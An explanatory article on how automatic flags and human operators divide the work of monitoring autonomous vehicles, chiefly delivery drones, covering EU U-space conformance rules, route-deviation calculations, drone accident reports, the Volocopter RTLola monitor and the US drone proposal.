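# Automatic flags and human operators in the monitoring of autonomous systems

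## What monitoring an autonomous system involves

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, crewless ships and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer on someone's behalf. Every such system has requirements, which are things it must do or avoid under a law, a permit or its operator's instructions, such as keeping to a speed limit or a planned route. Monitoring means finding out, while the system runs, whether it meets its requirements, and acting when it does not. Automatic flags and human operators can each do some of this work, and the hard part is dividing it between them. An automatic flag, or trigger, is a programmed check that raises an alert or starts an action when a stated condition holds. A human operator is a person who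 watches the system or answers its alerts and can intervene.

Suppose a drone is carrying a parcel across a town on an approved route and drifts 40 metres to one side, over a street that the route avoids. The pilot may well not see this directly, because commercial delivery drones often fly beyond their operator's line of sight, as the US congressional watchdog GAO noted in *Drone Deliveries Expected to Increase Substantially As Concerns About Safety Remain* (2026). The drift could still be detected by the drone's own software, a pilot looking at a map on a screen, a traffic service that receives the drone's position, or perhaps a passer-by.

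The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) covers U-space, zones where drones may fly only with the support of digital traffic services. Before each flight, the company flying the drone asks a certified service provider for authorisation. If the provider accepts, it must state the deviation thresholds, which set how far the drone may depart from its plan before it is flagged. A conformance monitoring service then checks whether the drone is following its plan and must alert the company when it breaks a threshold. The provider must also alert other drone operators nearby, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic units, and they must acknowledge the alert. Member states can choose whether to require this service in a given zone. Where they don't, the company must still respect the thresholds and find its own way of noticing when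 it has broken one.

### The four parts of a monitor

Any monitor, whether a program or a person at a screen, needs a requirement, an observation, a comparison and a response.

The drone must stay close to its reference plan, the recorded route against which the monitor compares its behaviour. Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, call this the "conformance basis". In air traffic control, it is typically the set of clearances currently in force for an aircraft. A U-space provider may change an authorisation in mid-flight, and a monitor still using the old version would flag the drone for following the new one.

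The observation is usually a stream of position reports, which can be wrong. In March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 at Durham climbed out of its geofence, a virtual boundary stored in software. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported that the likely cause was vibration, possibly from a worn motor, which had disrupted the drone's estimates of its position and altitude. The motors cut out automatically at 196 metres, and the drone fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the safety area. An onboard flag often uses the same position estimate that the drone steers by, so an error in that estimate can send the drone off course and also prevent the flag from detecting it.

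The *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), set out the order of steps for comparing a drone's flight with its authorisation. The provider matches the drone to an authorisation, checks that the authorisation is active, and then checks the drone's position against the thresholds. After that, "when possible", it checks the remaining terms and conditions of the flight. The words "when possible" suggest that the agency does not expect software to be able to test all of them. Position is easy to test because the software only has to compare a distance with a limit.

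The response to a failure can be as simple as logging it or alerting a responsible human, two examples given in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020). Control engineers use separate terms for stronger responses. In *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, "monitoring" means only recognising and indicating anomalies. "Supervision" adds action to keep the system operating, and "protection" means suppressing dangerous behaviour or avoiding its consequences.

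Designers can get the other parts right and still neglect the response. In June 2023, a Malloy T150 drone under manual control crossed its geofence. The software detected the breach, and the drone changed to an automated flight mode. The remote pilot reduced the throttle and changed back to manual. AAIB investigators found that the low throttle setting at that moment led to a loss of control that the pilot could not reverse. The drone hit the ground and was a total loss. According to the AAIB's *Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024), the safety case on which the regulator had authorised the flying lacked definitions and procedures for using geofences and responding to a breach.

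### Testing before, monitoring during, reviewing after

Testing, monitoring and log review happen at different times, though people often confuse them. Testing before release shows how a system behaves in the situations its makers thought to try. Monitoring covers a flight in progress, and log review takes place after it ends.

In computer science, runtime monitoring means using a program to check a running system against a formal rule, one written precisely enough for a machine to evaluate. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) likens this to formal methods, which use mathematics to establish that a design meets its specification, but notes that most formal methods are applied while the system is not operating.

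Log review places little burden on the system, which only has to record events, as *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) explains. A live monitor adds computation to a system that is already busy, which may matter on a small drone with a limited battery, but it can detect problems earlier. Reviewing the logs could show that the parcel drone flew over the wrong street and help the company prevent a recurrence, but it would happen too late to bring the drone back.

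Autonomous systems need monitoring even after thorough testing, because tests and proofs rest on assumptions about the world that may not hold. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes runtime monitors as checks that design-time assumptions still hold during execution. In *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat give the example of a quarry where driverless haulers follow set paths. They wrote the safety argument as contracts, each pairing an assumption with a guarantee. One contract guarantees that a hauler travels safely at 20 km/h, assuming, among other things, no deviation in braking, steering or travel path and no obstacle within 10 metres. If a hauler leaves its path, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the hauler is not about to hit anything.

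A route flag therefore shows that the vehicle is in the wrong place and also that the safety argument made before release may no longer apply. Ul Muram and colleagues tried their method on simulators of Volvo machines. Their work shows that engineers can build such checks, but it gives no error rates for a working quarry.

### Detecting a deviation, judging it and acting on it

Measurement can show that the parcel drone is 40 metres off its route, but not whether it should be there. It may have moved aside for a helicopter. The EU regulation requires drone operators to take action to avoid a collision when they receive traffic information, but it also requires them to stay within their deviation thresholds, so following the first rule can mean breaking the second. A flag that measures only distance cannot distinguish such a flight from one with a broken compass. IFAC's glossary defines a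 fault as an "unpermitted" deviation, which presupposes that someone has already decided what is permitted.

Software can help with part of the judgement. Reynolds and Hansman simulated an aircraft that turned 60 seconds late at a waypoint. Their measure of non-conformance rose when the aircraft did not turn on time and fell once it did turn. To work out what the aircraft was doing in the meantime, they compared its movements with several candidate paths: the assigned route, straight ahead, a direct line to the last waypoint, and a path based on a known type of past error. Straight ahead fitted best until the late turn began, and then the assigned route did. This method, which they call "intent inferencing", narrows down what the aircraft is doing but does not establish whether the crew had a good reason, which might depend on a radio call or a storm that the model leaves out.

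Acting on an alert is a separate task, and a different organisation may be responsible for it. EASA's guidance on traffic information makes clear that U-space service providers, which detect problems and alert drone operators, have no authority to give them instructions such as "climb" or "hold". The company flying the drone decides how to respond.

The choice of response can matter as much as detecting the problem. In December 2025 a fixed-wing drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain lost its command link and flew out of its geofence. A fault in its navigation module had kept it from switching to another source of position data. The ground operator failed to recover control, confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area, and only then ended the flight, sending it straight down. Nobody was hurt, according to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), which relied on the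 pilot's own report form. The company later added a clear alert for anomalies in position data. At Durham the motors had cut automatically, and the drone came down outside the safety area. The two accidents show that knowing a drone has left its geofence is not enough to choose a response, but they cannot settle whether an automatic cutoff or an operator's decision is better. An operator who stops to check the ground below also gives a faulty drone more time to travel.

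Operators sometimes notice a problem at once but still cannot prevent an accident. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) describes one such case. On 1 March 2026, after eight flights without incident, a Norwegian Coast Guard pilot was flying a Skyranger drone from a ship docked in Harstad. The pilot noticed the drone accelerate and stop responding to commands. It flew along a building and crashed into it.

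### Misses, false alarms and delay

A flag can be right or wrong in several ways, and the parcel drone can illustrate them all.

| What the drone does | Flag raised? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts 40 metres off its route | Yes | Correct detection |
| Drifts 40 metres off its route | No | Miss |
| Stays on its route, but a bad satellite fix places it 40 metres away | Yes | False alarm |
| Crosses the threshold for a second in a gust, then corrects itself | Yes | Nuisance alert |
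| Stays on its route | No | Correct silence |

A miss is a real violation that the monitor does not report, and a false alarm is a flag without a violation. A nuisance alert is correct under the monitor's rule but calls for no action. *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), guidance on cockpit alerts from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, attributes false alarms to a failure of the alerting system, including its sensor, and nuisance alerts to a system that is "functioning as designed". A better sensor will therefore reduce false alarms, but it will do little about nuisance alerts like the one caused by the gust, which require a change to the rule.

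The share of flags that are false also depends on the base rate, which is how often real violations occur, for example per flight or per flight hour. A monitor might flag 99 per cent of flights that leave their route and 1 per cent of flights that do not. If one flight in 1,000 leaves its route, 100,000 flights will include 100 real deviations. The monitor will catch 99 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about ten in every eleven flags will be false. If one flight in ten leaves its route, only about one in twelve of the same monitor's flags will be false. An accuracy figure without a base rate therefore gives little idea of how many of the flags an operator sees will be false.

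The remaining measure is detection delay. In another of Reynolds and Hansman's simulations, an aircraft flying at 300 knots missed a turn. A monitor using position alone took 23 seconds to detect this, by which time the aircraft had flown almost two nautical miles. Adding the aircraft's direction of travel cut the delay to 8 seconds, and adding its bank angle cut it to 4 seconds. A monitor using position and the control system's target direction detected the missed turn in less than a second. The extra motion data made the signal noisier, which raised the risk of false alarms. The target direction avoided that noise, but it works best when the monitor has the exact time of the turn, which it may not have in real flight.

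Each of the three measures is easy to satisfy alone. A monitor can avoid all misses by flagging every flight, or avoid all false alarms by never flagging. It can also be very accurate if it waits until the drone has landed, but by then it is only reviewing logs. Researchers therefore tend to report the figures together. The air traffic research summary *Conformance Monitoring* reports detection up to 7 seconds faster than a baseline method, with a false alarm rate under 10 per cent. The satellite-navigation standard quoted in the US Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) also treats missed alert, false alert and time-to-alert as a set.

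EASA's guidance shows how a requirement on one measure can leave another unspecified. A provider should alert the drone operator within 5 seconds, 99 per cent of the time, but the 5 seconds begin only when the provider detects the non-conformance. Before that, the provider should confirm that the drone has been outside its authorised volume, thresholds included, for more than 5 per cent of the time, so that a brief gust doesn't trigger an alert. The provision doesn't say over what period to count the 5 per cent. If a provider used the whole of a 20-minute flight, the drone could spend a minute outside its volume before the 5 seconds began. The agency also lets providers send a preliminary alert as a drone nears its boundary, which gives the operator more time to respond but will presumably produce more nuisance alerts.

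### Three views on who should watch

There are three broad views on how to divide this work between software and people. The first is that engineers should automate every check software can make and leave people the rest. The second is that a person should watch throughout, because some violations will be of a kind nobody wrote a rule for. The third is that software should flag problems and people should judge them. In its purest form, this is supervision by exception, in which the person attends to the drone only when the software raises a flag.

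## The case for automatic triggers, and how a route-deviation flag works

The first argument for automating every check that software can make is the volume of data. A company with 200 drones in the air, each reporting its position once a second, receives 12,000 reports a minute. A program can compare each one with a planned route, which a team of pilots could not realistically do, and it will work at the same rate in the eighth hour as in the first. If the company buys another 200 drones, it needs more computing power but not more people to check routes. The European Commission's definition of a U-space service reflects the same reasoning, since the service relies on "automation of functions" to give a large number of drones safe access to the airspace.

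A trigger also applies one rule to every flight. Two pilots might disagree about whether 30 metres off the route is too far, and the same pilot might be stricter at noon than at midnight. A program with a limit of 30 metres will flag a drone at 31 metres whoever owns it. This consistency matters commercially as well as for safety, because rival companies share the same airspace. The EU regulation requires service providers to handle traffic data without discrimination, whoever sent it.

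The software that raises a flag can also log the time, position and size of the deviation. EU providers must keep operational records for at least 30 days, and for longer if an accident investigation needs them. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2022) recommends keeping records of flight authorisations for five years. An investigator can use both sets of records to work out which limit applied to a flight and when the drone crossed it, without relying on anyone's memory.

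Perhaps the most valuable property of a trigger is that engineers can test it before anyone depends on it. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes such tests, done with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. The researchers first ran their rules on recorded flights, some of which broke the rules, and then against simulated systems, on the aircraft's own hardware and in flight. They kept each rule unchanged after the first stage, because changing it would have invalidated the evidence that it was correct. A company could also test a pilot on the recordings, but the pilot might judge the same flights differently a month later.

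An automatic rule with a badly chosen limit will be wrong for all 200 drones at once. The argument for automatic triggers also applies only to requirements that can be measured. Deviation from a planned route is easy to measure because the plan and the drone's position are already numbers.

### From a planned route to an alert

Suppose the parcel drone's next leg runs from a depot to a waypoint 800 metres east and 600 metres north. The leg is 1,000 metres long, and the drone should fly it at 15 metres per second. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

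The monitor first needs the current version of the reference plan. In U-space, the company asks the provider to activate the flight's authorisation just before take-off, and that activation also starts conformance monitoring.

Forty seconds into the leg, the drone reports an estimated position 376 metres east and 332 metres north of the depot.

The monitor then works out the expected state, meaning where the drone should be and how it should be moving. After 40 seconds at 15 metres per second, it should be 600 metres along the leg, at a point 480 metres east and 360 metres north.

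The difference between the observed and expected states is the residual. For a route flag, the main part of it is the cross-track error, the sideways distance from the planned line. On a straight leg over a short distance, the formula is:

cross-track error = |E × y − N × x| ÷ length of leg

Here E and N are the distances the leg runs east and north, and x and y are the drone's distances east and north of the start of the leg. For the parcel drone, this gives (800 × 332 − 600 × 376) ÷ 1,000, or 40 metres. A similar calculation, (800 × 376 + 600 × 332) ÷ 1,000, shows that the drone has covered 500 metres of the leg. It is therefore 100 metres behind schedule as well as 40 metres to one side. A flag that tests only cross-track error does not detect the delay.

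The monitor compares the residual with a deviation threshold. If the threshold is 25 metres, the drone has exceeded it.

Most designers will not want an alert for every small deviation, because position readings scatter and drones wobble in the wind. They often set the threshold so that a normally behaving drone stays within it 95 per cent of the time. One reading in 20 from a healthy drone will then fall outside it, or about three a minute at one reading a second. A persistence test filters out many of these by requiring the deviation to last, for example over three readings in a row.

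Waiting longer before raising a flag gives the drone more time to drift off course. If it is heading 12 degrees away from its planned direction, it moves sideways at about 3 metres per second, so another three seconds adds about 9 metres. Averaging also delays the alert. Baumeister and colleagues give a teaching example of a rule that raises an alert when a drone's average altitude over the past minute exceeds 300. A drone that jumped from 200 to 400 would spend 30 seconds at the wrong height before the average reached the limit.

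The last step is the alert. According to EASA's guidance, a useful alert contains the time, the drone's position, how many times the drone has broken its limits and, where possible, by how much. The count helps the person receiving the alert distinguish a first brief lapse from the tenth in five minutes, but it cannot show whether the drone moved aside for a good reason.

### Combining several measurements into one number

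A monitor can compare more than position. The difficulty is that sideways distance comes in metres or nautical miles and direction comes in degrees, so the two cannot simply be added. Reynolds and Hansman solved this by dividing each deviation by a limit of its own and averaging the results. They called the average the conformance residual, or CR:

CR = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (|observed − expected| ÷ limit)

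Here n is the number of states, or measured quantities, in the comparison. Each limit is the range within which a conforming aircraft should stay 95 per cent of the time. A CR of 1 means the average deviation is at its limit. Reynolds and Hansman treated anything above 1 as non-conformance, but suggested moving that threshold if a user needed more certainty or had doubts about the model or the limits.

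They used four states:

- **Sideways position**, with a limit of 0.5 nautical miles (926 metres), taken from a navigation performance standard for aircraft.
- **Track angle**, the direction in which the aircraft is moving over the ground, with a limit of 5 degrees.
- **Roll angle**, how steeply the aircraft is banking, with a limit of 10 degrees.
- **Target track**, the direction that the aircraft's control system is trying to reach, also with a limit of 10 degrees.

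Reynolds and Hansman estimated the last three limits themselves. If an aircraft is 0.4 nautical miles to one side of its track and 7 degrees off in direction, its position error is within the limit and contributes 0.8. Its track angle error contributes 1.4, however, so the CR is 1.1 and the monitor raises a flag. For the parcel drone, a sideways error of 40 metres against a limit of 25 contributes 1.6. If the limit for direction is 10 degrees, a heading 12 degrees off contributes 1.2, and the CR is 1.4.

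### Three simulated flights

Reynolds and Hansman tested the residual on a simulated aircraft flying at 300 knots along a route with two straight legs and one turn. Its autopilot corrected sideways errors, with noise that they tuned against recorded data from a commercial aircraft. The expected states came from a much simpler model, in which the aircraft flew exactly along the legs without wind or noise and turned at 1.5 degrees per second.

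In the first flight, the aircraft made the turn as planned, and the CR stayed below 1. In the second, it missed the turn and flew straight, and the CR quickly rose above 1. The speed of the rise depended on which states the monitor compared.

A rough calculation explains the differences. The table compares the simulated detection times with estimates of when the CR should pass 1, based only on the aircraft's speed, the model's turning rate and the four limits.

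| States compared | What pushes the CR above 1 | Rough arithmetic | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The actual and expected paths are 0.5 nautical miles apart | 22 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Position and track angle | The directions differ by nearly 10 degrees | 6 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Position, track angle and roll | The aircraft is level when it should be banking at 22 degrees, and the directions differ by about 4 degrees | 2.5 seconds | 4 seconds |
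| Position and target track | The target is still the old leg, more than 20 degrees from the new one | At once | Within 1 second |

Position is the slowest of these signs because an aircraft must fly the wrong way for a while before it is far from where it should be. Track angle shows the wrong direction directly. Roll changes earlier, because an aircraft banks before its direction changes much. The target track changes before that, because the control system needs a new target before it can begin the turn. By the same arithmetic, however, a missed turn of only 15 degrees would add 1.5 to the sum, giving a CR of 0.75, and the monitor would have to wait for a position error to build up.

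In the third flight, the aircraft turned 60 seconds late. The roll residual spiked when the aircraft failed to bank on time, and again when it made the correct bank late, while the model was flying straight. Reynolds and Hansman planned to study when a monitor should give "credit" for such behaviour, which would require the monitor to recognise a correct manoeuvre made at the wrong time.

Adding states does not always help. Suppose an aircraft flies parallel to its route but 0.8 nautical miles to one side. On position alone its CR is 1.6, so the monitor flags it. Its track angle, roll and target track show no deviation, so with all four states the CR falls to 0.4 and the monitor does not flag it. Reynolds and Hansman warned that the residual improves only when the added states are relevant, and they proposed investigating a version that keeps each state's deviation separate. For a delivery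 company that cares mainly about which street its drone is over, a separate limit on position seems essential.

The detection times are also close to a best case, because the simulation left out the surveillance system and the monitor received the aircraft's states without radar error or transmission delay. One flight per situation is enough to show how the method works, but not to establish its false alarm rate.

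A year later, a longer study by Reynolds and Hansman (2003), *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, applied the method to data from flight tests and simulators. They found that when aircraft were flying steadily, better surveillance allowed more effective monitoring than existing systems did. Monitoring was much harder during turns and other transitions because of uncertainty about both the plan in force and the model's predictions. They suggested reducing this problem with clearer procedures, more detailed models or access to the aircraft's own targets. A delivery drone that turns every few hundred metres could spend much of its flight in these harder conditions, but its owner can usually read its targets directly, which is an advantage over an airliner.

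### Corridors, geofences and ships' alarms

Many working systems use a corridor check, a simpler form of the conformance residual in which position is the only state. It raises a flag when the vehicle leaves the corridor, a strip of fixed width around the planned route.

A ship's cross-track alarm works the same way. The navigator enters a planned route in the electronic chart system and sets a distance limit on either side, and the alarm sounds when the ship goes beyond that limit. The navigator can choose a narrow limit in a channel and a wide one in open sea, where a few hundred metres rarely matter.

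A geofence surrounds an area that the vehicle must stay inside, or sometimes outside, regardless of its route. Air traffic controllers use a similar idea, as Reynolds and Hansman noted, when they watch for aircraft entering a "No Transgression Zone" during certain runway approaches.

The geofence monitor that Baumeister and colleagues used treats the boundary as a polygon and tests whether the drone's path crosses an edge. This is safer than testing only the latest position, because a fast drone could cut across a corner of a forbidden area between two reports. The team extended an earlier version of this rule to predict breaches too. The monitor computes the drone's distance from each edge and estimates how long it will take to get there. If a drone is 60 metres from an edge and approaching it at 5 metres per second, the pilot has about 12 seconds. The prediction will sometimes be wrong,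 for example when the drone was about to turn anyway.

In the EU, the risk assessment for some flight permits requires the company to define an area in which the drone will normally operate and a contingency area around it that gives the drone room to manoeuvre if something goes wrong. A breach of the inner boundary can then serve as a warning before the drone reaches the outer one.

In U-space, the corridor has limits in time as well as space. EASA's guidance describes a planned flight as a series of "4D volumes", which are blocks of airspace with limits on height, length and width and set times for entering and leaving. Arriving too early or too late therefore also counts as a deviation.

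The table compares how these checks handle three ways the parcel drone could depart from its plan. The corridor and the 4D volumes extend 25 metres to each side, and the geofence surrounds the whole delivery area. The residual compares the drone with the nearest point on its route and has limits of 25 metres and 10 degrees.

| Check | Flies parallel to its route, 40 metres to one side | Turns round and flies back along its route | Follows its route ten minutes late |
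|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Corridor | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Residual of position and track angle | No flag (CR of 0.8) | Flag | No flag |
| 4D volumes | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The geofence performs worst here, but it may still be the right choice. A drone surveying a field doesn't need to follow an exact line, so a corridor would raise alerts about harmless movements. A geofence also keeps working when the company changes the route inside it, whereas a corridor check needs the new route at once. The 4D volumes detect all three departures, but they need an accurate timetable, and a headwind could make a safe flight miss it.

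### How EU law sets the thresholds

Article 10 of Regulation 2021/664 makes the deviation threshold part of the flight authorisation. A company requesting authorisation submits its planned path in space and time, and the provider checks it against flights it has already authorised.

Neither the regulation nor EASA's guidance specifies a distance in metres. The guidance leaves member states to set the thresholds for each zone as part of a risk assessment. EASA's reason is that a sensible threshold depends on matters outside the providers' responsibility, such as how busy the airspace is and what level of safety the state will accept.

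The guidance suggests a method in which the company first plans volumes large enough to contain the drone 95 per cent of the time, allowing for the drone's performance, the operator's skill and the expected weather. The threshold then adds a margin around each volume. States can adjust the margin after observing how well drones keep to their plans.

The thresholds affect planning as well as alerts, because providers add them to each path when they check whether two flights conflict. Suppose each drone's planned volume reaches 20 metres to either side of its route and the threshold adds another 20. Two parallel routes at the same height and time must then be at least 80 metres apart, so a strip of airspace 240 metres wide has room for three. Cutting the threshold to 10 metres would make room for a fourth, but a smaller gust would then trigger an alert. A state therefore has to choose between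 fitting in more flights and sending fewer alerts. EASA describes the aim as balancing safety with "the efficient use of the airspace".

Article 13 requires alerts to the drone's operator, nearby traffic and air traffic units when a drone breaks its limits. EASA's guidance narrows this requirement for air traffic controllers. It asks for them to be alerted when the drone is likely to threaten crewed aircraft in controlled airspace, for instance because it is leaving the U-space zone or entering a part that controllers are closing. Without such a limit, controllers could receive an alert for every deviation, including those unlikely to threaten crewed aircraft.

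Under the guidance, providers should also detect a drone flying without an active authorisation, and one still in the air after its authorisation has run out. The second drone may be exactly on its route, but the provider may have promised the same airspace to someone else.

A flag can affect companies that did nothing wrong. Before activating a new flight, the provider should check that no non-conforming drone is nearby, so one drone off its route can keep others on the ground. This is a reasonable precaution, but it gives every company in the zone an interest in how often its neighbours' monitors raise flags.

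### The US proposal

The United States has proposed a similar arrangement but not yet adopted it. On 7 August 2025 the FAA published draft rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The Federal Register abstract gives the aim as "safe, routine, and scalable" operations, including package delivery, farming and aerial surveys. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would fly at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres), and companies would need approval for the area where they intend to fly.

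The draft's two main parts are Part 108, which covers the flights, and Part 146, which covers the companies that supply data services to them. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that these "automated data service providers" would watch for possible collisions and check that drones keep to their flight plans. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a provider would need FAA certification and a separate authorisation for each service, including conformance monitoring.

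A drone company could also monitor its own flights if it showed that it complied with Part 146. The EU regulation also allows this, and treats the company as a service provider with all of a provider's duties. Self-monitoring removes a step between detecting a problem and responding to it. It also means that the company whose drone left its route operates the flag and keeps the record, which makes certification more important.

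Congress had given the FAA 16 months from publication to issue the final rule, and the deadline passed on 7 December 2026. The rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, since 10 July. It was still there on the morning of 8 December, as Ryan reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, called for immediate publication of both parts, saying that operators had built their plans around the timetable.

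Much of the public dispute is about which aircraft must give way. Under the draft rule, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft near airports, in certain busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The FAA reopened public comment on this question in January 2026.

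Under any version of the rule, a route flag only compares a drone with its own plan. A drone exactly on its route has a residual of zero and raises no flag, even if a light aircraft that broadcasts nothing is flying towards it. Conformance monitoring makes a drone's movements more predictable for others, but avoiding a collision requires a separate check.

### Monitoring a cargo drone with RTLola

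Engineers put such rules on a real aircraft in the Volocopter project. The company worked for three years with researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the German Aerospace Center. They wrote the rules in RTLola, a language for describing conditions on streams of data, and used software that turns those rules into a working monitor.

An RTLola rule can contain input streams, output streams and triggers. Input streams carry sensor readings, such as altitude. Output streams are calculations on those readings, such as an average over the past minute. Triggers are conditions on either kind of stream, each with a message for the operator. Before the monitor runs, the software checks the rules for consistency and works out the resources they will need. It can then build the monitor into a separate reconfigurable chip, with a formal guarantee that the monitor will not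 interfere with the aircraft's normal operation. This addresses the concern that a live monitor will burden an already busy system.

Baumeister and colleagues describe five sets of rules, including the geofence and a set that identifies the drone's phase of flight from rotor speeds and other readings. Because the drone's sensors report at different moments, the monitor calculates how often each condition held during the past second instead of relying on single readings. Engineers used the flight-phase rules on recorded flights to find points where the phase was unclear.

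The third set checks a remote-control system that Volocopter had bought from another company. Some of its rules are simple, such as requiring log messages to be numbered consecutively. Others set time limits. If the connection to the main controller fails, the system must switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds, or the monitor reports a violation. A person watching a screen could hardly time that. Volocopter could also give aviation authorities the results as evidence that the purchased system met its requirements.

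The fourth set covers the battery, voltage drops, acceleration and disagreements between sensors before take-off. The fifth covers the equipment that helps the drone avoid other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, but an attacker can fake these broadcasts, so the monitor checks them against a second sensor. Similarly, a second source of position data might allow a route flag to detect an error in the position estimate that the drone steers by.

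The team flew its tests on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms for 40 kilometres. Not every set of rules reached flight testing, but each ran in at least two of the four test environments. For the final flight test of the flight-phase rules, the engineers placed the monitor in the ground station, where it checked that it could always identify a phase and reported its results to the station the remote pilot was using.

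The project is good evidence that engineers can write such rules formally and carry them from recorded data to a flying aircraft without rewriting them. It offers much less evidence about accuracy, because Baumeister and colleagues report no rates of misses or false alarms. Their main finding is that engineers should keep the rules separate from the code that connects them to each test environment. That separation let the team adapt quickly when Volocopter changed its hardware, and it presumably makes repeated testing practical.

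They also give no explicit reason for sending alerts to the remote pilot instead of having the monitor act. They probably did so partly because they designed the monitor as an aid. They describe the in-flight monitor as supporting the pilot by checking that the drone stays within limits such as a geofence, and RTLola's triggers produce messages for an operator by default. They may also have been cautious. Volocopter's aircraft are meant to meet a standard of one failure in a billion flight hours, and the monitor has to go through the same kind of validation as the other safety-critical components. A mistaken command to land could bring 200 kilograms of cargo down in the wrong place, whereas a mistaken message would take up some of the pilot's attention. Baumeister and colleagues present automatic responses, started by the monitor without notifying the pilot first, as something engineers could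 now begin to develop.

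## The case for a human operator

Volocopter's monitor sent its messages to a remote pilot, who had to work out what they meant and what to do. Supporters of human operators regard this as the central task in monitoring. A route flag shows only that a vehicle's movement differs from the record of where it should be, and someone has to find out why before anyone can choose a sensible response.

### Why a route alert goes off

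Air traffic controllers face this problem when they use route adherence monitoring, a tool that marks an aircraft's label on the screen when the aircraft leaves its expected path. SKYbrary's *Route Adherence Monitoring (RAM)*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, lists six situations that can set off the alert and advises controllers to identify the cause before acting. The causes in the table come from that list, and the implications are inferred from them.

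| Cause of the alert | Where the fault lies | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The controller gives the pilot a new route but does not enter it in the system | The record | Enter the new route and let the aircraft continue |
| The aircraft's operator changes the flight plan, but the control unit never receives the message | The record | Confirm the route with the pilot, check it for conflicts and update the plan |
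| A controller enters a new route, but nobody sends it to the pilot | The record, which shows an instruction the pilot never received | Send the instruction if it is still needed, or restore the old route |
| The system fails to update the expected path | The record | Update it by hand |
| The pilot flies around bad weather | Nobody | Check the new path for traffic, agree a way back and update the record |
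| The pilot accepts a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar callsign | The crew | Correct the pilot, and make sure the other aircraft gets its instruction |

In the first four cases the alert is a false alarm, because the pilot has broken no requirement. An automatic command to return to the recorded route could make the aircraft disobey a valid instruction, perhaps turning it back towards traffic that the controller had just moved it away from. Someone still has to correct the record, because other tools use it too. SKYbrary warns that an uncorrected record will make software for predicting conflicts between aircraft raise false alarms and miss real conflicts.

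Unsent instructions often come from a division of labour. One controller plans routes while another talks to the pilots, and each may assume the other has passed on the change. In these cases the alert is useful because it may be the first sign that the pilot never heard the instruction. Callsign confusion is harder to sort out because a pilot who has accepted the wrong clearance will sincerely report following it. The controller therefore needs to ask which clearance the pilot has, not just whether the pilot is complying.

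The crew can also have the outdated plan. Don Trekell, an instructor quoted by the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2025), said that pilots crossing the North Atlantic were flying the routes they had originally filed instead of their amended clearances. Business aviation makes up about 5 per cent of traffic there, but Trekell said its error rate was higher than that of other traffic. A monitor that still used the filed route would not flag these pilots.

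SKYbrary's list does not include how often each cause occurs, so it cannot show that most alerts are harmless. Pilots do make real errors. *Air traffic management (ATM) procedure deviation by pilots* (2025), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation, reports 215 incidents in 2023 in which pilots departed from air traffic rules or procedures, and 210 in 2022.

The argument from faulty records is also weaker for drones than for airliners. If a U-space provider sends each route change to the drone and its monitor in one digital message, no controller can forget to type it in and no pilot can mishear a callsign. Messages can still fail to arrive, but engineers can build checks for that. Better records would still not show why a drone moved aside for a storm or a helicopter.

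### Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for

A route flag cannot detect a crane that a builder puts up beside the parcel drone's route on the morning of a flight, or a street market that moves to the square below, just as it cannot detect a light aircraft that broadcasts nothing. A pilot watching the drone's camera might recognise the problem without having seen a rule about cranes or markets.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea that people judge unusual cases better than machines as one of the "hopes" behind human oversight. It cites research in which operators caught errors by automated systems, but calls the overall evidence mixed.

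The argument that people can notice new hazards requires more of the operator than the argument about faulty records does. A controller can investigate an alert after it sounds, so a person on call may be enough. But no alert sounds when a drone approaches an unexpected crane, so somebody has to be watching already, and people's attention tends to fade during long, uneventful watches. Anyone who makes this argument is therefore also arguing against supervision by exception, at least in its purest form.

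### Leaving the route for a good reason

The parcel drone's route avoids a street to protect the people on it. If the only way to avoid a helicopter is to fly above that street, a human operator can compare the two risks and decide that a few seconds over the street are better than a collision.

Under a US federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command of an aircraft is "directly responsible for, and is the ..." its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires, and must explain the decision in a written report if the FAA asks for one. The regulation relies on the pilot's judgment instead of trying to list every good reason for leaving a route.

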